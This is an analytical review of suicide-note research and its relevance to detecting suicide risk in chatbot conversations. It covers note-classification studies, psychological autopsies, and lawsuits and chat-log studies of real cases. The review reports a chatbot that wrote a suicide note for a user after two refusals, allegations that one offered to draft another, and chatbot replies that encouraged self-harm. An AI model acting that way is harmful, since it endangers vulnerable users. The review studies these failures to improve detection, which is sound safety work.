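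Burdensomeness appeared in only two of the genuine notes but eight of the simulated ones, which counts against using it as a warning sign. The difference would not be significant with the usual correction for small samples, so it is poor evidence that mentioning a burden makes suicide less likely. It does show that people with no wish to die readily think of being a burden when they imagine someone who is suicidal. The same may be true of explicit talk about suicide. Ioannou and Debowska summarise an older study by Osgood and Walker, in which simulated notes contained more references to the act of suicide and more abstractions such as "life" and "fate". Genuine notes contained more terms of endearment and more requests for a response, such as asking the reader to understand.

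Ioannou and Debowska also looked at which features occur together. They used a statistical method that maps features, placing those that often share a note close together, and then divided the map into regions by eye. In the genuine notes, instructions lay close to affectionate themes, while in the simulated notes they lay in the same region as anger. A combination of features could be better evidence than any single one. However, a map of 67 features drawn from 33 notes can be interpreted in many ways, and the same regions might not appear in another sample.

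### Length, structure and human judgement

Pestian and colleagues asked 11 mental health professionals and 31 trainee psychiatrists to decide which of the 66 notes were genuine, and compared their accuracy with that of machine-learning algorithms. According to the abstract, the trainees were right 49% of the time, the professionals 63% and the best algorithm 78%. The detailed results differ slightly, at 51%, 61% and 74%. Guessing would give 50%. By the detailed results, the best algorithm classified about nine more notes correctly than the average professional.

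Length and structure accounted for much of the difference between genuine and simulated notes. Genuine notes averaged 109 words and simulated ones 66. The genuine notes also had about twice as many sentences, simpler language, more numbers and more past-tense verbs. When Pestian and colleagues trained the best algorithm on all the notes, the formula it produced used reading level, sentence structure, punctuation, proper nouns and similar features, but no emotional themes. An algorithm can therefore beat psychiatrists at telling genuine notes from simulated ones without using hopelessness, guilt or the other content that makes a note alarming.

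Jones and Bennell (2007), in *The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules*, looked for the smallest set of features that would separate the genuine notes from the simulated ones in the same collection. Genuine notes had shorter sentences (13 words on average, against 17), more words of affection (3.9 against 1.9) and more instructions (2.1 against 1.1). About as many genuine notes (26) as simulated ones (27) gave a reason for the suicide.

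These counts are not adjusted for length, and the genuine notes were longer. Per 100 words, the averages work out to about 3.7 words of affection in genuine notes and 2.9 in simulated ones, and 2.0 instructions against 1.6. Genuine notes still contain more of both, but the difference is between a fifth and a third rather than about double. Jones and Bennell also counted "dear" as a word of affection, so an ordinary letter opening raised the score.

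Jones and Bennell's best rule used only sentence length and affection. Its AUC was 0.82, meaning that for a random pair of one genuine and one simulated note, it would rate the genuine one as more likely to be genuine 82% of the time. When they tested each note with a version of the rule built from the other notes, they classified 68% correctly. At the cutoff they considered best, the rule identified 73% of the simulated notes but misclassified 27% of the genuine ones. That error rate may be tolerable in a police inquiry with other evidence, but would be serious in a system meant to detect people at risk.

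In Bennell, Jones and Taylor (2011), in *Determining the Authenticity of Suicide Notes*, the researchers rebuilt the rule from 46 of the notes and tested it on the other 20. Its AUC fell to 0.73. The new rule was:

score = 0.57 − 0.10 × (average words per sentence) + 0.29 × (number of affectionate words)

A higher score points to a genuine note. The invented note from Ruth to Tom in the previous section has eight sentences averaging 7.75 words, not counting the signature, and one affectionate word, "love". Its score is 0.57 − 0.775 + 0.29 = 0.085, which converts to a probability of about 52% that the note is genuine. If Ruth had begun with "Dear Tom", the probability would rise to 59%. Her statements that there is nothing left to try and that her family will have an easier time without her don't affect the score.

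Bennell and colleagues also tested whether training could help people to judge the notes. In their first study, 50 students rated the 20 notes. Half of them had learned that genuine notes have shorter sentences and more affection, but both groups performed at chance (AUCs of 0.50 and 0.49). The second study, with 97 students, used four levels of training:

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
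| The two features, with advice to ignore everything else | 0.57 |
| The same, with worked examples and feedback | 0.64 |
| The same, with exact cutoffs | 0.55 |
| Statistical rule, for comparison | 0.73 |

The cutoffs probably made judgement worse because they often conflicted. Students learned that a note was likely to be simulated if its sentences averaged 11 words or more, or if it had two or fewer affectionate words. Ruth's note would count as genuine by the first test and simulated by the second. The tests conflicted in this way for about 40% of the notes in the study.

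Of the untrained students who were asked, 88% also thought that a genuine note was more likely to give a reason for the suicide, which was not true of these notes. Experience may not correct such beliefs, since Bennell and colleagues cite a study by Snook and Mercer in which police officers also performed at chance. These results are a reason not to rely on intuition about what a suicidal person sounds like, including when writing rules for a classifier. They don't show that people are bad at recognising risk in someone they can question.

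All of these studies used notes from the same 66 writers, so their agreement on length and affection is not independent confirmation. In *A content analysis of suicidal notes*, Fekete, Eklics and colleagues studied a separate set of 113 notes from Hungary, written by people who died, people who survived an attempt, and non-suicidal people who wrote on request. They found no significant difference in word count between the suicidal and non-suicidal writers, so the greater length of genuine notes may be specific to the Los Angeles collection. The suicidal writers used more negation, more absolute words and more emotional language, and seemed more preoccupied with themselves, while the others wrote "we" more often.

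Simulated notes also come from people who are unusually calm. Jones and Bennell point out that these writers had little at stake and may have relied on stereotypes about suicide that have changed since the 1950s. They suggest collecting notes from people who have thought about suicide but did not act. Those notes would be a harder test, because their writers would know from experience much of what healthy volunteers had to imagine.

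### People who died and people who survived an attempt

People who survived an attempt make a better comparison group in one respect, because they wrote their notes before a real attempt and for real readers. But comparing their notes with those of people who died doesn't isolate suicidal intent. Many survivors fully intended to die and lived because someone found them or the attempt was less dangerous than they expected. A feature equally common in both groups may therefore still be a strong sign of intent, and any difference between the groups may reflect the means used or how quickly help arrived.

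In 2007, Handelman and Lester compared the two groups using the word-counting program LIWC. Notes by people who died had more references to other people, more positive emotion and more future-tense verbs, but fewer references to metaphysical subjects such as religion. The positive emotion fits the affection that coders have found in genuine notes, so a warm or calm tone is no reason to assume that a writer is safe.

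Other comparisons contradict parts of this. In Hungary, Fekete and colleagues found that people who died expressed fewer feelings and blamed others more than survivors did. In *A content analysis of online suicide notes*, Synnott, Ioannou and colleagues found more anger and more references to other people in survivors' notes, and more religious references in the notes of those they classified as having died.

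The online study used the material closest to chat, 100 posts from 2007 to 2014 in which people announced their suicide on a website. The researchers didn't know who had died, so they assumed that writers who posted nothing for at least two years afterwards had died and that those who posted again had survived. But someone who stopped posting may have recovered, opened a new account or lost interest in the site, and someone who posted again may have died later. Synnott and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If many writers were put in the wrong group, real differences between the groups would look smaller than they are, and some apparent differences may have more to do with who keeps using a website than with who died.

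Goodbyes (38% of all posts), a negative view of oneself (29%) and loneliness (23%) were among the most frequent features in both groups. The figures for each group are less reliable, because Synnott and colleagues report goodbyes in 44% of the survivors' posts and 41.3% of the others, and two groups of 50 with those shares could not average 38%. The study also can't show whether these features indicate intent, because it included no posts by people who were lonely or disliked themselves but were not suicidal.

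Burdensomeness is the feature most likely to mark the more dangerous cases. In *Perceived burdensomeness and suicidality*, Joiner, Pettit and colleagues (2002) had raters assess two samples of notes for burdensomeness, hopelessness, emotional pain, and the desire to control one's own feelings or other people. Burdensomeness was more pronounced in notes by people who died than in notes by people who survived their attempts. Among those who died, it was also associated with more lethal means. Both results held when the researchers accounted for the other themes, none of which showed either association.

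Hopelessness and emotional pain could still matter, but both may be so common among people who attempt suicide that they can't distinguish those who die. Burdensomeness is not a sufficient test either. Gunn, Lester and colleagues found it in only about one in ten of the Tasmanian notes coded for *Thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness in suicide notes*, so a search for burdensomeness alone would have missed about nine in ten of those writers. Such a search could also flag people who are not suicidal, since the theme was common in simulated notes.

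Age and sex can also create a false difference. A 1990 study by Brevard, Lester and Yang found more self-blame and wish for punishment in notes by people who died than in notes by survivors. *Menninger Motives for Suicide in the Notes of Completed and Attempted Suicides* (1992) repeated the comparison while controlling for age and sex, and the difference disappeared. People who die by suicide tend to differ in age and sex from people who survive an attempt, so in any study that doesn't control for both, including the online one, the way older men write may look like a sign of lethal intent.

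### People who left a note and people who left none

Only a minority of people who die by suicide leave a note, so what researchers learn from notes comes only from that minority. *Understanding for Prevention* reviews earlier studies, in which the share who left a note ranged from 3% to 45% and was typically about 25%. Gunn and colleagues studied 261 notes from 1,091 consecutive suicides in Tasmania, or about one note for every four deaths. In the American data described earlier, the share was 31%.

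Part of the variation comes from what investigators record. The Granada study found notes in 37% of its cases, but it included only the 286 of the province's 743 suicides that had a sufficiently detailed forensic report. If none of the others left a note, the share among all 743 would be 14%. Relatives may also hide or destroy a note, and an investigator who looks only for paper may miss a message on a phone.

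Researchers disagree about whether people who leave suicide notes resemble those who don't. Jones and Bennell conclude that most evidence shows no significant demographic difference, although Gleser and Gottschalk proposed in 1960 that the two groups have different psychological problems. In Granada, the groups differed significantly only in the method of death. That difference may partly reflect how much officials rely on a note when the physical evidence is ambiguous.

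In the large American study by Rockett and colleagues, the share who left a note was eight percentage points higher among women than men. The Spanish results are compatible with this difference. In Granada, about 37% of both sexes left a note, but the sample included only 65 women, so a gap would have had to reach about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant.

Even if people who leave notes are similar in age and marital status to those who don't, their states of mind may differ. Impulsive suicides often happen without a note, so instructions and settled farewells are probably more common in notes than in the thoughts of suicidal people generally. Jones and Bennell consider the question of whether note-leavers are representative to be of little relevance to police work, where the task is to tell a genuine note from a forgery. It matters much more for prevention, because a system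 built on the language of people who leave notes may fail to recognise those who don't.

### Distressed people who are not suicidal

This research rarely compares suicide notes with writing by people who are distressed but not suicidal, the comparison that would matter most for a chatbot. Someone who has lost a job, is grieving or has been depressed for months may write about pain, guilt and hopelessness without any thought of suicide. Neither healthy volunteers, who are not distressed, nor people who survived an attempt, who were suicidal, can substitute for this group.

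The choice of comparison group could change the results considerably. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that hopelessness appears in 40% of texts by suicidal people, 5% of texts by healthy people and 30% of texts by people who are depressed but not suicidal. The likelihood ratio is 8 when suicidal writers are compared with healthy writers, but only 1.3 when they are compared with depressed writers. Hopelessness would then mainly indicate distress, and a classifier trained on suicide notes and healthy people's writing would flag many unhappy people who were not suicidal.

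The practical and affectionate themes can also appear in letters by people who are not suicidal. Someone about to have a heart operation might write, "The insurance papers are in the desk. I'm sorry I've been so short with you lately. I love you all, and if this goes badly, look after Dad." This letter contains instructions, an apology, love and something close to a farewell, which are most of the common features of a suicide note. Neither simulated notes nor notes by survivors can show how often people write such letters without suicidal intent.

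Research on patients offers some indirect evidence. In *Perceived Burdensomeness as an Indicator of Suicidal Symptoms*, Van Orden, Lynam and colleagues studied 343 adult outpatients at a university psychology clinic. Feeling like a burden predicted signs of suicidality even after the researchers controlled for hopelessness, one of the most reliable known predictors. Because everyone in the study was attending a clinic, this was a more demanding comparison than one with healthy volunteers. The finding supports asking a distressed person whether they feel like a burden. But the study examined patients rather than their writing, and someone who isn't suicidal may write "I'm such a burden" after asking a friend for a lift.

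To test the note categories properly, researchers would need to compare texts by suicidal and non-suicidal people who were similarly distressed and writing for similar purposes. The coders shouldn't know which writers were suicidal. If burdensomeness or instructions were still more common in the suicidal writers' texts, that would be evidence that these features mark intent. Existing studies meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

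### Can psychological autopsies fill the gap?

Psychological autopsies can cover people who left no note, and they can compare people who died by suicide with depressed people who didn't. They can therefore address two of the weaknesses of note research, but critics question whether the autopsies' evidence is reliable enough.

One of the main concerns is that hindsight can make ordinary behaviour look like a warning. Suppose a man gives his fishing rods to a nephew in spring and dies by suicide in June. His family will probably remember the gift as a farewell, while the family of a neighbour who did the same and is still alive may have forgotten it. *Understanding for Prevention* describes people who visited a doctor or an emergency department shortly before they died, and notes that others understood the significance of such behaviour only afterwards. Mejías-Martín and colleagues regard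 this as a failure to assess risk. That may be right in individual cases, but the study did not count people who made similar visits and did not die by suicide, so it can't show how much warning the visits gave.

Defenders of the method reply that investigators can limit hindsight bias by asking about specific symptoms and dates, and by checking answers against medical records made before the death. Kelly and Mann (1996), in *Validity of DSM-III-R diagnosis by psychological autopsy*, compared diagnoses from psychological autopsies with those clinicians had made while the person was alive, and found good agreement. This suggests the method can identify serious mental illness reasonably well. However, this check is possible only for people who had seen a clinician, and it can't confirm whether someone privately felt like a burden.

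Critics also question how reliable grieving relatives' reports are. A widow may play down a quarrel because she feels guilty, or emphasise an illness because it makes the death easier to understand, and she may not know what her husband was thinking. In *Psychological autopsy studies as diagnostic tools* (2012), Hjelmeland, Leenaars and others argued that relatives can't reliably answer most of the questions needed for a psychiatric diagnosis, and that researchers should stop using psychological autopsies to make diagnoses. Leenaars, who developed the coding scheme described earlier, and his colleagues still saw a use for the method, and recommended interviewing many people about each death and analysing their accounts in depth. Several informants can correct one another's gaps and biases, though they may also have settled on a shared explanation before they are interviewed.

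Finding comparable controls is also difficult. If researchers interview living controls directly but rely on relatives for the people who died, they are comparing two kinds of evidence. Interviewing friends and relatives of both groups makes the method more consistent, but the relatives of a living person aren't grieving and haven't spent months searching for an explanation. If the controls are people who died in other ways, the informants for both groups are bereaved, although an accidental death doesn't prompt the same search for signs of despair.

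The best reply to this criticism is that some differences are large. In the studies pooled by Favril and colleagues, mental disorders were about three times as common among people who died by suicide as among controls. Biased memories could exaggerate that gap, but they would have to be very widespread to create all of it. This reply is much weaker for subtler findings, such as whether a person had seemed lonelier than usual, because a small change in what relatives remember could produce the whole effect.

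Coding a note doesn't rely on relatives' memories, but hindsight can still bias it. The assistant who coded the notes for Jones and Bennell didn't know which were genuine, but in a study of only genuine notes, every coder knows that the writer died. They may read Ruth's "I just want some quiet" as a wish for death, when the same words from an exhausted parent would seem to be about sleep.

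## How do messages to a chatbot differ from suicide notes?

Ruth's "I just want some quiet" would be even harder to interpret if she had typed it alone to a chatbot. The other lines of her note help to explain it, and people who find such notes usually soon learn what happened to the writer. A chatbot receives a few words at a time, often from someone who hasn't decided anything and who wants an answer.

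### Length and completeness

Suicide notes are fairly short. The 139 genuine notes analysed in *Revealing semantic and emotional structure of suicide notes with cognitive network science* (Teixeira, Talaga and colleagues, 2021) averaged 120 ± 12 words, close to the 109 words of the genuine notes from Los Angeles. The 12 is probably the standard error. If so, the standard deviation is about 140 words (12 × √139), and individual notes differed greatly in length.

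Single messages to chatbots are much shorter than suicide notes. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues asked 1,058 people to chat with a language model about everyday tasks they chose themselves. The median message was 13 tokens (words or parts of words), or about ten words. In the live customer-service chats analysed in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), customers' text had a median length of 19 words, and about a quarter of the conversations contained only one customer message. Neither figure comes from people in distress, who may write much more, so the figures indicate only the usual length. By that measure, Ruth's sentence about losing her job and not being able to carry on would be a fairly long message.

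A single chat message gives a reader much less text than a suicide note, but a user's full history can give far more.

Messages to a chatbot also depend on what came before them, whereas a suicide note is usually a finished text, written for readers who can't ask what it means. Jin and colleagues found that 57% of users' messages extended or built on an earlier request, while 25% opened a conversation. A message like "And if that doesn't work?" could be about a printer or a last attempt at treatment, and a reader would need the earlier messages to tell which.

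Users also leave much unsaid. Jin and colleagues had participants privately record why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. These thoughts differed in content from the messages, and leading language models had difficulty inferring them from the conversation. In one example, someone who asked a routine question about preparing for a trip was anxious about travelling abroad. If people leave out their worries about a trip, they may well leave out suicidal thoughts, which are much harder to admit.

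### Addressee and purpose

People usually write a suicide note when they have decided to die, or are close to deciding. Notes can express mixed feelings, so the decision may be less settled than a farewell suggests. They are written for the people left behind, and so can include apologies, declarations of love and practical details such as where to find the car papers. A user who fully intends to die may have no reason to write any of this to a chatbot, because it won't grieve or need the information.

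Some people choose a chatbot because they don't want to tell another person. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI use and mental health, then surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. The most common reason for turning to AI was fear of what would follow if they told someone, rather than lack of access to care. They feared they might burden someone they loved, face judgement or set off consequences they couldn't control.

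This gives the word "burden" a second meaning. Someone who writes "I don't want to burden my sister with this" is explaining why they are talking to a chatbot, not claiming that their sister would be better off without them. The same person may feel both, but a coder who combined the two would find burdensomeness in many users who only want to avoid worrying anybody.

A message to a chatbot also usually asks for something. A user may want help ("How do I stop thinking about dying?"), information ("Will my doctor tell my parents if I say I'm suicidal?") or company ("Can you just talk to me for a bit?"). In each of these invented examples, the writer still seems to be looking for something that might help. Some genuine notes also ask for a response, such as understanding, but their writers don't expect to receive it.

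### Sophie Rottenberg's log and her note

Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from the people closest to her. She was 29 and had left a job as a health policy analyst in Washington earlier in 2024. She spent that summer travelling and climbed Kilimanjaro, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026). In the autumn, she told her parents that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and they thought her search for a new job was the cause.

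She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist, and her parents put her in touch with doctors about her physical health. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her therapist had not known she was suicidal, and her mother, Laura Reiley, says neither her parents nor her best friend knew how much she was suffering.

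Months later, the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. She had mostly used it to look up recipes, edit her CV and cover letters, and suggest names for a puppy. She had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. She asked it for a morning routine to steady her mood and repeatedly sought its advice about medication and sleep.

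She also told it that she was having suicidal thoughts and that they were interfering with her recovery. ChatGPT praised her courage in saying so and listed steps that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. Clinicians have since criticised its replies for answering her requests without exploring her state of mind.

In an interview for RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Reiley recalled that her daughter had listed her family, friends, money and health as good things in her life, but had still written that she would take her own life after Thanksgiving. The message stated an intent and a time, but her daughter died about ten weeks after the holiday. Coders of genuine suicide notes rarely see a plan that the writer put off. In December, anyone following the conversation might have wrongly felt relieved.

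Rottenberg asked ChatGPT to write her suicide note. It refused the first two times, but the third time it wrote the note that she left for her parents. Reiley says the writing didn't sound like her daughter. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that the company had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. The spokesperson said the company designs its safeguards to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide users to real-world help.

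Reiley had the note from the start, but she learned only from the log that her daughter had been disclosing suicidal thoughts for months, had named a time and had kept looking for ways to feel better. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, also saw signs of shame in it. A note comes from one moment and contains what the writer wants its readers to know, while the log covers several months and includes things Rottenberg had chosen not to tell her parents.

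The log is also incomplete, since it contains only what she typed to ChatGPT. We can't tell from it whether the chatbot kept her from confiding in people. Reiley told NPR that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would probably have come out in her relationships, and that her daughter might still be alive. In WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine*, she said that nobody can know whether her daughter would have been more inclined to talk to a person without it.

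### Notes written by chatbots

When a suicidal person leaves a note that a chatbot composed, the person intends to die, but most of the wording comes from a program that learned from other people's writing. The note therefore doesn't fit the usual categories of genuine and simulated. If it contains an apology, a coder can't tell whether the person wanted to apologise or the program produced one because suicide notes often contain apologies.

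Theory-based coding is even less reliable when a model drafts the note, because judges infer a state of mind from the way a person writes. Word counts and sentence lengths would mainly reflect the model's style. Under Bennell and colleagues' rule, asking the model to make the draft more affectionate would raise the estimated probability that the note is genuine, although nothing about the person had changed.

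A suicide note drafted by a chatbot still has some value as evidence. Asking for one is a sign of intent, however the note is worded. A person who leaves the note also adopts its contents, much as someone does by signing a printed card. Any names, memories or instructions they supplied are their own, but to separate these from the rest, a researcher needs the chat log, with the original request, the drafts and the changes the person asked for. Anyone who collects recent notes should record how each one was written, where this is known.

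Coroners might once have taken an unfamiliar style as a sign that somebody else had written the note, but now it may mean only that a chatbot wrote it. A chatbot could also write a plausible note for someone who wanted to disguise a homicide. Officials rely on notes so heavily that a typed one is now a good reason to check the dead person's devices, even if forged notes are as rare as Acinas and colleagues believe.

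It is unclear how common machine-written notes are. In the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, the family's *First Amended Complaint* similarly alleges that five days before he died, he told ChatGPT he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that ChatGPT then offered to write a first draft of a note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Futurism's *Don't Look Away* reports that he left no note. If so, his wish to spare his parents guilt, which a coder would have looked for in a note, appeared only in a chat log.

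### Disclosure spread over months

The Raine lawsuit and a later one over the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, give the most detailed public accounts of when users disclosed suicidal thoughts. These accounts, including the dates, are the plaintiffs' allegations. The dates for Carrier come from Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), and those for Raine come from his family's lawsuit and press reports, including Fortune (2025).

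| | Adam Raine | Alice Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Homework, autumn 2024 | Computer problems, November 2023 |
| First mention of suicidal thoughts | December 2024 | March 2024 |
| Later disclosures | A suicide attempt in March 2025, and thoughts about his parents' guilt in April | A wish to harm herself in January 2025, questions about suicide in April, and thoughts about how to do it in June |
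| Death | April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Time from first mention to death | About 4 months | About 16 months |

In both accounts, the user kept talking to the chatbot about ordinary matters while also disclosing suicidal thoughts. Carrier asked for advice about work and relationships, and Raine discussed politics, philosophy, girls and his family, according to the Oman Observer. According to the complaint, Carrier first mentioned suicidal thoughts when she asked for help dealing with them. She might not have written a suicide note that month, and if she had, it would have been very different from that message.

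The first disclosure in a chat log may come long after the first suicidal thought. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. The company also argues that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In Carrier's case, the only reply to set against the complaint is a general one. Two months after the suit, a company spokesperson told NPR that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time.

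The Raine complaint also contains figures from OpenAI's own monitoring, which Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* sets out. A classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Its confidence was above 50% for 181 of the messages (just under half) and above 90% for 23 (about 6%). The weekly increase is harder to interpret, because someone who uses a chatbot more will also send more messages that a classifier might flag.

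According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Even if the user raised the subject first, the chatbot's replies can influence his later wording. People who code suicide notes can usually assume that the wording is the writer's own, but in a long chat some of the user's wording may come from the chatbot.

Counts of disclosures also depend on what people count. In coverage of the same lawsuit, IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports 41 expressions of suicidal ideation by Carrier, while KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* reports that she told ChatGPT of such thoughts more than a dozen times. The counts may differ because a single conversation can contain several statements.

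### What researchers counted in real chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) coded the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067.

The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, some for users' messages and some for the chatbot's. A language model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. It flagged 81 messages that scored at least 9 for suicidal thoughts, and two of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 69. That is about one in every 5,700 messages, including the chatbot's. The strict cutoff reduced false alarms, but the researchers didn't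 check all the messages below it, so the true number could be considerably higher.

Their definition covers explicit statements of a present or future wish, intent or plan to kill oneself or do oneself serious physical harm. It groups suicidal ideation with intent and includes self-harm by people who don't want to die. It excludes past suicidal thoughts, figures of speech and text the user has written for somebody else.

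Under these rules, Ruth's note would not count if she pasted it into a chat, because she addressed it to Tom and never says outright that she wants to die or plans to kill herself. The usual note categories, such as apology, farewell and practical instructions, would not count either. The codebook has a separate code for isolation, which is close to thwarted belongingness, but none for burdensomeness. The exclusions are reasonable for a descriptive study, because users often paste in emails, song lyrics and stories. A safety system with the same rules would ignore a draft suicide note unless the user also said something explicit to the chatbot.

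The chatbots' responses to the 69 messages were inconsistent. They acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. This last figure may be too high. When Moore and colleagues checked ten messages that the model used to label the messages had marked as facilitating self-harm, a majority of the human raters agreed with that label for only three. The researchers confirmed every suicidal message by hand, but they don't report doing the same for the chatbots' replies.

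One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The study has no health records for the others, so it can't show whether explicit statements were more common before a suicide attempt than at other times.

### Risk in the course of a conversation

Suppose Ruth never wrote to Tom but used a chatbot for three weeks. She asks it to fit her CV on one page. A few days later, she asks what helps people who wake at three every night, and then how to put the car in her husband's name. In the third week, she asks it to write something loving for her daughters to open on their eighteenth birthdays. When the chatbot offers to finish the CV, she answers, "Never mind the CV."

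People who aren't suicidal send messages like these every day. But together they include a practical arrangement, affection for daughters she may not expect to see grow up, and a plan for the future that she has dropped. "Never mind the CV" is worrying only because of what came before it, and would be good news if she had just mentioned a job offer.

Conversation-level detection means judging risk from a whole exchange or from several. It can combine weak signs and compare a message with how the same person wrote a month earlier. As an example with invented numbers, suppose three of Ruth's messages are each twice as common among users who intend to die as among other users. If the messages are independent signs, their likelihood ratios multiply to 8 (2 × 2 × 2), much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If all three have the same cause, such as a house move, the combined ratio could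 be little more than 2.

Signs in real conversations probably overlap. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations for features that could harm a user's mental health. A feature that appeared in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different features tended to appear together. The study concerned chatbots' replies, but signs in users' messages are likely to cluster too, because people stay on a subject. Several flagged messages from the same evening are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

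Research on human conversations supports using context. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) collected 258,228 messages from 1,406 members of Chinese group chats and used them to test how well language models assess suicide risk. The models did worse without the surrounding dialogue, and signs of high risk appeared only after several turns. However, other members of a group chat may ask questions that draw these signs out, and a chatbot may not.

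*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety system for mental health chatbots. The system detected risk well across whole conversations but was less sensitive for individual turns. Most of the difference arose because the system and the human annotators nearly always agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but agreed less often on the exact turn at which it first appeared. The lower sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that single messages contain no signs of risk. Some are quite explicit, and a system that waited for a pattern before responding to them would be dangerous.

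Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that chatbot safety should be evaluated mainly on whole dialogues, because risk often builds up over days or weeks. Their opinion article draws on reported cases and on tests with scripted or simulated users. They also recognise that even a full dialogue can fail to show a person's risk, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They recommend following up what happens to users after a conversation, including their sleep, behaviour and contact with services.

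### Which logs become public

The publicly available logs come from a small, unusual group of users. Moore and colleagues recruited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and kept only English logs that showed signs of delusions. Where the model was known, about 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. The findings may not hold for newer models or for users who are depressed but not delusional.

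In the other cases, families, lawyers and journalists decided what to publish. Reiley, a journalist, gave her daughter's log to NPR, which printed a few passages from nearly 1,800 pages. Raine's lawyers chose the extracts in the complaint. Mukesh (2025) reports in *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life* that they also gave his account data to The Washington Post. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint used "selective portions" of his chats that needed more context. The company first filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. As the defendant, OpenAI also has an interest in which parts it selects.

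Collections of suicide notes are also selective. The 139 notes Teixeira and colleagues analysed came from sources such as newspapers, books and diaries over more than 60 years, and editors may have preferred the more eloquent ones. But the logs have a further weakness, because nearly all of the well-known ones involve a death or serious harm. Researchers cannot compare them with the conversations of people who told a chatbot they were suicidal, got through the crisis and never had a reason to publish what they wrote. AI companies have many such conversations, and Moore and colleagues recommend that they share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

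## Which signals from notes carry over to short messages?

Until AI companies share such conversations, the closest evidence comes from studies of crisis chats, counselling emails, forum comments and what teenagers type on their phones. Many of these studies compare suicidal people with others who are also distressed, which research on suicide notes rarely does.

*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) covers the most signals. The researchers analysed 3,309 chats between suicidal users and volunteers at Sahar, an Israeli online crisis service. In 312 of the chats, a volunteer and a supervisor had judged the danger so immediate that they involved the police or a child protection bureau. The researchers counted phrases from 38 categories, such as loneliness and hopelessness, and tested which categories distinguished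 these urgent chats from the rest. An odds ratio above 1 means that a category's phrases were associated with urgent chats when the other categories were held constant, and a ratio below 1 means that they were associated with non-urgent chats. The model was only moderately accurate (AUC 0.69), and it predicted the staff's decision because nobody knew which users later attempted suicide.

All the example messages in this section are invented.

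### Hopelessness

Hopelessness in a note usually helps to explain a decision. Ruth's "There is nothing left to try" comes after the lost job and the sleepless nights. In a chat, the same thought may appear as "There's no point any more", without any context. A student giving up on an essay at midnight could write that, and so could someone whose visa application has failed for the third time.

People describe suicidal feelings in a few words when someone asks. In *Negative self-appraisal* (Madsen and Harris, 2021), 474 adults in an online survey listed up to five reasons for wanting to die, and most answers were one to seven words long. Hopelessness was the second most common of eight themes, accounting for 318 of 1,841 reasons, and it predicted higher scores on a scale of suicidal symptoms. But that analysis also included more than 200 people who gave no reasons and were scored zero on every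 theme, so part of the association reflects the difference between having any reason to die and having none.

In the Sahar chats, hopelessness was not a significant predictor of an urgent chat. All the users were suicidal, and many in both urgent and non-urgent chats probably felt hopeless. A hopeless message is therefore a good reason to find out whether the user is thinking about suicide, but this evidence does not suggest that it indicates how soon they might act.

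### Burden and apology

Writers of suicide notes may say they are a burden, either to explain their death or to persuade their family it will cope without them. A chatbot user might write, "They'd manage better without me." Someone thinking of resigning from a school committee could send the same message, so the reader needs to know who "they" are and what "without me" means.

The best evidence that burdensomeness carries over to live text comes from a Japanese email counselling service, which advertises to people who search online for suicide-related terms. Sueki, Takahashi and Ito (2023), in *Characteristics of the content of consultation texts*, analysed the messages of 519 users, most of them female and under 20. Users with strong suicidal ideation often wrote about being a burden to parents or other family members, hating themselves, and suicide and death, but relatively little about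 communicating with the people around them. Everyone in the study had sought counselling, so mentions of being a burden helped distinguish these users from other people seeking help.

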